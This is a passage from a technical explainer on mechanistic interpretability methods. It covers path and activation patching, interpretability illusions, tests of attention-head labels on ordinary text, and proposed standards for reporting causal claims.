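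Any change in the answer must then come from the sender's effect on the receiver, and that effect can't reach the receiver through another attention head. It can still pass through MLPs, because Wang and colleagues let those respond. To measure the sender's direct effect on the answer, they used the final residual stream as the receiver.

Path patching can separate two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. Head 7 might affect the answer only through a later head, or it might write to the answer directly while the later head reads its output and strengthens or weakens the result. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a general formalism for claims about where a model produces a behaviour.

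### How the set-up changes the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared changing a prompt by replacing a key word with a similar one and by adding random noise to the word's vector. They restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL as it completed factual statements. The peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement, so the facts appeared much more concentrated in a few layers.

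Noise can also stop heads from working normally. In the Mary-and-John task, the name movers of GPT-2 small usually put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name, the heads put nearly equal attention on the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference. With word replacement, restoring the same heads recovered all of it. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement where possible, because it gives the model an ordinary sentence.

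Results also depend on which words are changed. Changing the second "John" and measuring logits detected only one of the three name movers. With the two names at the start of the sentence changed instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three.

The choice of measure matters most for heads that work against the answer. In the run with a replaced name, the right name's average probability was only 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by no more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda therefore missed one of the two negative name movers when they measured probability. They found both using the difference between the two names' logits, which they recommend. This difference is also unaffected by heads that raise all names' logits equally.

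The last choice is how many layers to restore at once, called the window. For windows of three, five and ten MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. Groups of heads may interact in the same way, so a group's effect can't simply be divided among its members.

### A swap that works through an unused pathway

A component's activation can hold several kinds of information, so researchers often try to swap only one of them. They choose a direction $v$ of length 1 and change only how far the activation extends along it. If $h$ is the activation on the current prompt and $h'$ the activation on the other prompt, the result is

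$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Researchers often find $v$ with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for a direction along which swapping activations between prompts changes the answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion.

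Their simplest example is a network that takes a number $x$ and outputs the same number. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. The first unit holds $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third holds $x$ and passes it to the output.

Next, we swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. A correct swap would produce the same output, but this one leaves the third unit unchanged. It uses the difference in the first unit to switch on the second, which no real input does.

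Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. On the Mary-and-John task, the S-inhibition heads send a signal that steers the name movers away from one of the two name positions. The researchers fitted one direction for this signal in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The percentages below show how much of the logit gap between the right and wrong names each swap removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

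| What they swapped | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The fitted direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The fitted direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is the part that the MLP's output matrix cancels, so it cannot affect anything later. Removing it should do no harm if the direction is one the model uses, but it eliminated most of the effect. Swapping the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. (For that direction, "disconnected" means the part that the name movers' queries ignore.)

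### The reply, and what it leaves standing

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the disconnected-part check to the third unit of the small network, which plainly carries $x$ to the output. Moving that unit's value from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ gives an output of 5. After they removed the part of the direction that the output weights cancel, the output was only 1.8, so the direction failed the check even though both sides consider it sound.

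This is a valid objection to using the check alone. Makelov and colleagues partly anticipated it. They note that rotating the hidden units swaps the roles of the suspect direction and the sound one, but they argue that such a rotation is less natural in a real transformer, where it would have to mix different components.

The reply also disputes the size of the GPT-2 result. The fitted MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit gap but changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues interpret as a null result. They point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also count as removing about half of the gap. But the average gap in this task is about 3.5 logits, much larger than in their example, so a component that removes half of it matters even if it never changes the answer by itself.

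The two groups' measurements agree. In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search and changed about 4% of answers with the MLP and 70% with the residual stream. They too conclude that the MLP holds hardly any information about name position. So even after their reply, a successful swap along a fitted direction does not show that the component normally carries the information.

In the reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also fitted a direction inside each head of layer 8, and swapping activations along any one of these directions didn't change the answer. When they fitted a direction across both L8H6 and L8H10, two of the S-inhibition heads, the swap changed the answer less than 20% of the time. These heads share the signal with others, so a swap that leaves the answer unchanged is weak evidence against a head's label, particularly if we don't also measure the logits.

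### Whole-head swaps and unnatural states

Swapping the whole output of head 7 avoids the search for a direction, but it still combines one head's output from one prompt with everything else from another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a circle to illustrate the problem. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius $r$ centered at the origin. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the vertical one from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from its center.

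Researchers have found that several common interventions push activations outside their normal range. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can be misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. Such a pathway doesn't matter if we only want to make the model answer "blue", but it does if we want to know how the model produces "blue" without the intervention.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often swaps use such pathways by adding artificial ones to four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The added pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which swaps had depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", they fitted directions in models altered with three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range.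 The added pathway produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successful swaps.

In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen swapped the whole residual vector at one position and found no successful swap (0.0%) that relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This supports whole-activation patching, but the check is incomplete. It caught 80% to 94% of the swaps that succeeded through the three visible kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen also did not swap the outputs of single heads.

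The results for fitted directions were less reassuring in Qwen2.5-7B, which Liu and Chen had not modified. When they made the search avoid the first direction it had found and a few main directions of variation, about 30% of its successful swaps on subject–verb agreement appeared to depend on abnormal neuron activity. They could not confirm that these swaps used the wrong mechanism, because the model had no artificial pathway to switch off.

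### Four tests of the same head

Even a swap that uses the model's normal pathways may not transfer what the head's label implies. Quirke studied this with four tests on heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The main example is Qwen's clock arithmetic, with questions such as "What time is two hours before seven?"

The first test is whether the heads are necessary. The five selected heads passed it in the ablation described earlier, with a loss of 1.875 nats. The remaining tests focus on L0H0, the most important of the five.

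The second is decodability, or whether a simple classifier can read information about the task from a head's output. Classifiers trained on the outputs of the five heads selected for a task identified the type of task with 77% to 91% accuracy in Qwen. But random heads from the same layers were at least as easy to read, so this accuracy is weak evidence about the selected heads in particular. Decodability also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, the first unit holds $x$ exactly, so a classifier could read it perfectly, but the output doesn't depend on that unit.

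Quirke found a similar gap in prompts of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$. A direction in Qwen's residual stream clearly separated addition from subtraction. Quirke added this direction to push the model toward the other operation, with 32 trials each way, and the model never gave that operation's answer. One of the two pushes barely affected the model, so that push was a weak test.

The third test is same-prompt repair. Quirke zeroed L0H0 everywhere and then restored its original output at some positions. Restoring it in the second half of the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage, while restoring it where the model gives its answer repaired only 0.06. The head therefore has its effect while the model processes the question. L23H12 showed the opposite pattern in Qwen's ordinary arithmetic, with 0.02 of the damage repaired at the prompt and all of it at the answer. Repair shows when a head's output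 matters but not what it contains, because the test restores the head's entire output.

### The controls for transfer

The fourth test moves the head's output into a prompt that calls for a different operation. If L0H0 carries the instruction to add, its output from an addition prompt should make a subtraction prompt behave more like addition. Other parts of the output could produce a similar change, so Quirke compares the result with two controls. Suppose the target asks for the time two hours before 7:00, which is 5:00. These invented examples show what each source prompt tests:

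| Source prompt | Role in the experiment | What should happen if the head carries the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours after 7:00 (9:00) | The main transfer | 9:00 becomes more likely |
| Two hours before 11:00 (9:00) | Same-computation control | Little change, since the target already subtracts |
| Two hours after 3:00 (5:00) | Same-answer control | 5:00 becomes less likely, because adding would give 9:00 |

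If 9:00 also becomes more likely in the same-computation control, the head is passing on something other than the operation. The same-answer control tests whether the head is passing on an answer. If it is, 5:00 should become more likely even though the source prompt requires addition.

L0H0 failed this comparison earlier, with a gain of 1.209 nats in the main transfer and 1.338 in the same-computation control. The scores of unsuitable answers, including impossible ones, also rose, which fits Quirke's view that the head passed on broad context. The transfer figures have no confidence intervals, so we can conclude only that the operation made no visible difference, not that the control had a larger effect.

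The head's position makes this result less surprising. L0H0 is in the first layer, so it reads only the tokens and can't use other heads' output. It could pass on the word "after", but it could just as easily pass on the numbers and the wording around them.

When Quirke moved the outputs of five heads in Mistral between prompts that asked for different comparisons, such as largest and smallest, the share of prompts for which the model ranked the right answer first fell from 73.0% to 64.5%. In the same-answer control, where the two prompts shared an answer, it fell from 72.5% to 60.0%. Because the swap was about as disruptive in the control, the lower accuracy is not evidence that the heads carry the comparison.

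Other heads passed the repair test almost perfectly but transferred nothing:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in the source prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, properties of digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 nats |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 nats |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 nats |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 nats |

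None of the heads that Quirke tested for transfer carried a computation cleanly into another prompt. But the full set of transfer controls covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 questions per task and fixed wording. MLPs or larger groups of heads might still carry the operation.

A test that keeps failing also needs a positive control, a case where it should succeed. Quirke has two. In the first, adding a function vector to Qwen raised its success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0%, but only when the prompt left the task open. The second uses a small transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation in a compact form in its residual stream, and changing that stored state made the model give the other operation's answer 94% of the time, against 33% for the strongest random change. The other two runs did not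 form such a state, so they couldn't test the method. Both successes involve the residual stream, and neither shows that the test would detect an operation carried by one attention head in a large model when the prompt calls for a different operation.

### Whether transfer is a fair demand

Whether a failed transfer counts against a label depends on what the head is supposed to write. If head 7 writes the colour itself, its output from the blue-bike prompt should push the model towards "blue" in similar prompts, including ones that list no blue bike. If head 7 instead writes a signal for "second entry", which a later head uses to fetch the colour, moving that signal into a prompt where the second bike is green should make the model favour "green". A researcher who measured only "blue" would then report a failure, even though the signal had transferred correctly.

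Most of the signal from the S-inhibition heads concerns whether the repeated name came first or second, not which name it was. Moving the signal between sentences with opposite orders should therefore make the model choose the wrong name from the sentence it is reading, and Makelov and colleagues measured this effect. Before running a transfer test, we have to work out which answer the proposed role predicts in the new prompt.

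Even then, the value we insert may be incompatible with the new prompt, and the behaviour may depend on a distributed part of the model's state, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. In Quirke's test, the target prompt still contains the word "before", and every other head can attend to it, so one head that carried "after" would have to outweigh all of them.

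Quirke's function vector shows that this is a serious obstacle. The vector worked well in open prompts, but its success stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The vector did carry information about the task, so failing to override a prompt can't prove that a head's output lacks such information. Quirke therefore does not claim that the operation is absent from the heads.

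It is fair to require transfer to other prompts when someone claims that a head carries a reusable operation, such as an instruction to add that works in any prompt. That requirement is too strict for the claim that head 7 copies the requested colour from short lists. For that claim, swapping the head's output between two lists that differ in one colour changes the context enough, provided that a swap between lists with the same colour has no similar effect. If the swap fails, we could try a prompt that leaves the colour open, such as "Ben's bike is" with no list before it. If that worked, it would show that head 7's output can convey a colour when nothing competes with it, but not that the model uses it to look colours up.

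## Testing the label on ordinary text

Swapping head 7's output between two short lists can show that the head carries the colour in those lists, but the label "lookup head" implies that it also looks things up in recipes, emails and computer code. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the usual practice of choosing a task, finding the heads that matter for it and naming them after it. Researchers who work this way are unlikely to notice if a head also does something else.

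A template can also make a wrong label look right. In the bicycle prompts, the only description connected with Ben is the colour we ask for, so a head that attends to any description connected with the person just named would pass as a lookup head. In a novel, the same head would attend to "tired" or "late" even when there is nothing to look up.

### Misses and false alarms

To check a label on ordinary text, we take a large random sample and decide what counts as the head acting. This could be a high attention weight on something other than the first token, a long output vector, or a change in the model's predictions when we ablate the head. We then write a rule, based on the label, for where the head should act, and compare the rule with what the head does. Here are invented counts for a million positions:

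| | Head acts | Head does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Label predicts action | 4,000 | 1,000 (false alarms) |
| Label predicts no action | 6,000 (misses) | 989,000 |

The label's precision, the share of its predictions that are correct, is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. Its recall, the share of the head's activity that it predicts, is 4,000 out of 10,000, or 40%. So the label describes something the head does but misses most of its activity. Because the head is usually inactive, the label is still right at 99.3% of positions, so overall agreement would hide these misses.

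Researchers made both comparisons for a feature in a two-layer model, which they found by training a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the second attention layer. The feature seemed to respond when "board" should come next by induction, as at "chalk" in a text that has already mentioned a chalkboard. They wrote a rule for this pattern and searched a million tokens for places that matched the rule but where the feature was inactive. They found 68, which they called false negatives because they were treating the feature as the detector. In the table, these would be false alarms. They read all 68 and found that each technically fitted the pattern, but "board" was clearly the wrong continuation, so the rule was too crude. The feature was also often weakly active in places that didn't match the rule, though its strong activity mostly occurred in places that did. Anyone who refines a rule after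 reading its errors should test the new rule on fresh text.

The same study shows that a correct label can be incomplete. Nearly all of the "board" feature came from one head, L1H6, which also behaves as an induction head on repeated random tokens. But ablating L1H6 on ordinary text also switched off features for punctuation, underscores and variable names in computer code. On tokens where the underscore feature was active, removing L1H6 raised the loss from 0.53 to 0.84, while removing another head in the same layer raised it only to 0.56.

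The choice of sample determines which errors we can find. For the copy-suppression head L10H7, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its benefit to the model. The label fitted 80% of the sampled predictions, which is evidence that it covers most of what the head does where the head matters most. We can't use this sample to find cases where the label predicts suppression but the head does little. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

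In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on each head of GPT-2 small and derived rules for its features from the weights. One rule predicts that a feature is active at "then" when "If" occurred earlier. They scored the rules by precision and recall, and found that they worked fairly well in early layers and worse in later ones.

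Their test used equal numbers of passages with the strongest activity and with no activity, which overstates precision on ordinary text. Suppose a rule fires at 90% of the positions where a feature is active and 10% of those where it is not. The rule's precision is 90% in a balanced sample, but only about 8% in ordinary text if the feature is active at 1% of positions there.

Friedman and colleagues also found rules that depend on a word being absent. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but "twitter" earlier in the text draws the attention away and suppresses the response. Checking for false alarms would reveal this, but reading the feature's strongest examples would not, because they exclude texts in which "twitter" has suppressed the feature.

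### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined heads of Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad sample of text. Their tool shows where a head attends in many passages and splits each match score into contributions from pairs of features. If $f_a(x)$ is how active feature $a$ is in vector $x$, and $d_a$ is the feature's direction, then

$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\,(W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K d_b)$$

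Each term measures how much one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position together raise or lower the score. A similar sum describes what the head writes. Luger and colleagues call these breakdowns attributions.

One head performs a looser form of induction in poetry. At "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The largest term in the attention score pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promotes another line break. It matches similar sounds instead of identical tokens, but it still copies the token it finds, so "induction head" is a reasonable label. Other heads match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle".

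The second head already had a label from earlier work, which found that it helps compute the width of the current line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broader text, it also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning when the tokenizer has split the word, as from "ability" to "interpret". It attends within years too, since the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776". The head is therefore polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated behaviours. As a further check, Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters. They treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because a visible difference may not affect the attention score.

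The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way, and the attributions were consistent with the head handling all of them. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. A label based on the examples would have wrongly implied strong attention for 1987 to 1999.

Earlier work called the third head an answer-selection head because it picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Its strongest examples on broad text included dialogue and other passages in which the model was about to repeat something from the context, but no multiple-choice questions. The head always seems to copy what it attends to. It finds that content by matching features that mark content as relevant with features that indicate the model is about to produce it. These features differ from case to case, but the head's key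 matrix maps them close together. In the line-width head's year behaviour, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general behaviour, but they are not convinced. They have no description of that behaviour precise enough to test on every example. The label "attends to relevant content" would fit almost anything the head did, so counting misses and false alarms would be pointless until someone specifies in advance which content is relevant.

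The fourth head attends between places, people and teams, and its examples were hard to interpret. It attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. This suggested that the head avoids items that belong with the current one, a behavior Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression. The name refers to suppressed attention, whereas copy suppression lowers a word's logit.

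The test used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, though one city was foreign. From the country's token, the head attended to the foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The head's weights are consistent with this behavior. In the residual stream, vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions (a mean cosine of 0.17). After the head turns them into queries and keys, the cosine is −0.47, while for foreign cities it is close to zero.

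The label did much worse on ordinary text. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found part of what the head does with places. The 98% comes from one type of sentence, and nobody has measured the label's recall on ordinary text.

### Content that an earlier head has moved

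One example that didn't seem to fit was a passage about a trip to Zambia that also mentioned Ivory Coast. At "Ivory", the head put 0.87 of its attention on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Judging by the tokens, we would call this noise or conclude that the head attends to articles.

The attributions suggest another explanation. The largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian organisation mentioned earlier in the passage, and its weights write the Zambian features that the later head reads. So "a" seems to have carried information about Zambia that the earlier head put there. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10.

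These falls overstate the evidence for same-set suppression. With 51 other African countries in place of Ivory Coast, the median attention was 0.27, so most of the fall from 0.87 also happened with a typical country that doesn't match Zambia. The more relevant comparison is 0.27 with 0.08. The swap also changes only the later position. To confirm where the Zambian content came from, we could remove what the earlier head wrote at "a" and check whether the attention from "Ivory" falls.

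A rule based only on words could therefore miscount both misses and false alarms for head 7. If an earlier head had copied "blue" to a full stop and head 7 looked up the colour there, we would record a miss, even though head 7 was doing what its label implies. The rule should instead refer to the content at a position, and we would need a way to measure that content other than reading the token.

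### What patterns and changed inputs leave untested

The four case studies use attention patterns, attributions and changed inputs, but none removes the head it describes. They give good evidence for the reading claim, especially where Luger and colleagues predicted how attention would respond to a new sentence and then checked. The attributions also support claims about what the heads write. But the studies don't test whether the model's predictions depend on the heads, or whether the described behaviour is how each head contributes. For example, the 98% result shows where the country token attends, but not how this affects the model's prediction of the next word.

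An older study of head L1H4, in a small four-layer transformer without MLPs, went further. Kadem and Zheng cite it as an example of one head serving different functions in different contexts, and they warn that ablating such a head shows how important it is but not which function matters. The study found a way around this problem. The researchers first sorted about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern, from 5,000 training texts, into simple behaviours. The most common was attending to a few preceding tokens, but a large share of the rows fitted no category they had defined.

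They then built prompts for three behaviours. At one position in each prompt, they made the head attend only to the first token, and measured how the model's prediction of the right next token changed.

| Behaviour | Right token ranked first | Mean probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a line with deeper indentation | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
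| Attending to preceding tokens | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same change at other positions had much smaller effects. This is evidence that the model uses all three behaviours, because each intervention affected the head only where it was showing one of them. The evidence is limited because the prompts came from templates, the researchers didn't make the same change to comparable heads, and a head attending to the first token may still write something. Applying the intervention to randomly sampled text where the head shows each behaviour would connect this evidence to the scope claim.

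Browsing can also miss a head's extra behaviours. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* examines all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by looking at the ten features most associated with each. The researchers warn that a polysemantic head could appear to have a single role if one role dominated its top ten features.

The head may also be the wrong unit to label. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into smaller parts that can span several heads, and finds that the parts behind attention behaviours usually do. Even attending to the previous token was spread across heads. Luger and colleagues had earlier looked at a stricter kind of spreading, in which a behaviour is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when we look at several together. They reported no confirmed case of it in a large language model. A behaviour shared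 among heads that each make sense alone wouldn't count. In either case, a label could be accurate about one head and still leave out most of how the model produces the behaviour.

### How stable labels are across samples

If a label describes a lasting property of a head, a new sample of similar text should give the same label. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) checked this for 1,088 heads in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They labelled heads from their average attention on a copying task, using categories such as previous-token head, induction head and first-token sink. They then repeated the procedure with newly drawn words in the same format.

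The labels agreed for 77% to 87% of heads. The rest changed category even though the task and prompt layout stayed the same. Halving or doubling the category thresholds changed 7% to 35% of labels. These figures cover only the copying task, so we can't infer from them how many labels would stay the same on ordinary text.

High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about the label of interest. Makou and colleagues mainly identified induction heads by their attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which other papers would call duplicate-token attention. They also tried the usual criterion, attention to the token after that copy. The two criteria gave the same label for 86.9% of heads. But only about 27 heads counted as induction heads under the first criterion, while 100 reached the same attention threshold at the usual position. Overall agreement was high because most heads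 attend mainly to the first token or have no dominant pattern, so the choice of criterion rarely changes their label.

Labels in GPT-2 small have changed in a similar way. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) rescored heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled in their study of the Mary-and-John task. All three previous-token heads kept their label, but only two of the four induction heads did. L0H5 replaced L0H10 as a duplicate-token head. The paper chose its previous-token and induction heads from the ten that scored highest for each label, so a head that lost its label may still show the behaviour to a lesser degree.

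A model may compute an answer the same way even when the labels or components differ. Makou and colleagues used an automated method to find circuits for copying rare and common words. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for words of different frequency shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. Yet adding the connections found for only one frequency group improved accuracy on the other groups 97% as much as on its own. Conversely, Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and others, who found that a name mover can keep its general role, and so its label, across sentence templates while carrying entirely different internal signals.

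## What to report, and how much evidence each use needs

Most readers of a claim like "head 7 is the lookup head" will not repeat the experiments behind it, so they have to judge it from what the researchers report. A paper can describe an ablation in detail without explaining why the result supports the label. Several proposals from 2026 would change what researchers report, and some would also change the experiments.

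### Stating what a causal claim assumes

The result of an experiment supports a causal claim only if certain conditions hold. Economists call these conditions identification assumptions and expect authors to state them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. Their protocol has five requirements:

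1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the method that is supposed to reveal the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it failed, or say what finding would count against it.
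5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the key assumptions were false.

Suppose we claim that head 7 carries the requested colour, because swapping its output between two lists changes the model's answer about Ben's bike. This assumes that the inserted output acts through routes the model normally uses, that the colour is the only relevant difference between the lists, and that the gap between the logits of "blue" and "green" measures lookup. To test the second assumption, we could swap outputs between lists that give Ben's bike the same colour but differ in some other way. If the gap changed just as much, we would have to withdraw the claim about colour.

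Lin and Liu also list completeness among the assumptions of activation patching, meaning that the tested components account for every causal pathway. We need that assumption to call head 7 *the* lookup head, but not to call it one of several.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers to show that the problem exists. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, in place of an argument that the score identifies a cause. Three more did this in part. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

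The audit is weak evidence about the field, because Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and one person coded them. Two coders then rated 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but this is hardly informative because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't contain one. The coders also agreed only slightly more than chance on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The number of papers that substituted a validation score was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements.

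The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. A swap can score as well through an unused pathway as through the normal one, so we can't tell from the score which pathway produced the result.

### Controls that lack the claimed variable

Disclosure leaves the experiments as they are. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks for a particular kind of control. Each positive result needs a comparison that matches the original intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable in the claim. If $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the intervention on variable $C$ and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the matched control, then

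$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

and only this difference counts as evidence about $C$. Adapted to head 7, the controls are as follows.

| Evidence for the label | What else could explain it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Removing head 7 hurts the answer | The head matters for text in general | Remove heads from the same layer that matter as much in general |
| Inserting head 7's "blue" output moves the answer toward "blue" | Any foreign output would disturb the answer | Insert its output from a list with a third colour, and from a neutral text of the same length |
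| Changing a direction that predicts the colour changes the answer | Any direction fitted this way would do so | Fit a direction to scrambled colour labels |

The first control is stricter than Huang's, which matched the layers of the heads but not their general importance.

Eftekharizadeh tried the standard on a question about self-explanation. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had picked a certain wrong option. This cue made them choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The study then tested whether the models used the cue again when they explained their answers. In the strongest case, a fitted direction predicted the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and changing it had a larger effect than changing a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so a researcher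 who had used only the random direction as a control would have reported a success.

The standard also requires researchers to check the size of the changes they make. If inserting the "blue" output shifts the residual stream three times as far as inserting the control output, a larger effect on the answer may be due only to the larger shift. One model in the study passed the test on one measure, but the two interventions made changes of different sizes, so Eftekharizadeh reports the pass together with that alternative explanation.

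When a control fails, the variable's effect is "not established" for the tested pathway, but it hasn't been ruled out. Head 7 could fail all three controls and still look up colours in a way the tests didn't cover.

### Scores for necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Researchers also need common measures if they are to compare results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, define three for any set of components $S$. Write $M$ for the model's average performance on the target behaviour and $s_B$ for the average change in performance on behaviour $B$ when we replace the output of $S$. Then

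$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{necessity} &= 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without } S}}{M_{\text{intact}}}\\[4pt]
\text{sufficiency} &= \frac{M_{\text{only } S}}{M_{\text{intact}}}\\[4pt]
\text{specificity} &= \frac{|s_{\text{target}}|}{\sum_{B} |s_B|}
\end{aligned}
$$

The last sum runs over the target behaviour and the control behaviours. "Only $S$" means we replace the activations of everything outside $S$. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the necessity and sufficiency of $S$ with those of random sets of the same size.

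In the earlier self-repair example, removing head 7 reduced the logit gap from 3.0 to 2.6. Its necessity is therefore $1 - 2.6/3.0$, or 0.13, even though it contributed 2.0 of the original 3.0 logits. A low necessity score can mean that other heads compensated.

The necessity formula also gives the wrong sign for log-probabilities, because they are negative. Huang's copying prompts had an average log-probability of −0.83, and zeroing one of the selected heads lowered it to about −1.24. The formula then gives $1 - 1.24/0.83$, or about −0.5, as though removing the head had helped. Converting the averages to typical probabilities of 0.44 and 0.29 gives a score of about 0.34. So we should use the formula only with a measure that is positive in the intact model and for which zero means no ability.

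Specificity depends on the number of control tasks. In Huang's experiment, intervening on a head worsened copying by about 0.41 nats and addition by 0.27, which gives a specificity of 0.6. If the intervention had harmed both tasks equally, the score would be 0.5. With ten control tasks, equal harm to every task would give a score of 0.09, so a specificity score means little unless the researchers also report the scores of comparable heads.

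Sufficiency tests suit whole circuits better than single heads. If we replace every other component's output, head 7 receives no useful input and will score near zero even if its label is correct. Restoring head 7's original output in a changed prompt is a fairer test, and Barez and colleagues also include a measure of this kind.

Barez and colleagues also suggest reporting coverage, the share of prompts on which the intervention has at least a minimum effect. An average loss of 0.4 nats could mean 0.4 nats on every prompt, or 4 nats on a tenth of them and nothing on the rest, and only the first would support a claim about lookups in general. They acknowledge that thresholds like this minimum are partly arbitrary. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general.

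### Fixing the test before seeing the result

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the effect looks convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't valid under that practice, because each look gives chance another opportunity to mislead. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version has a half-width after $n$ tests of

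$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

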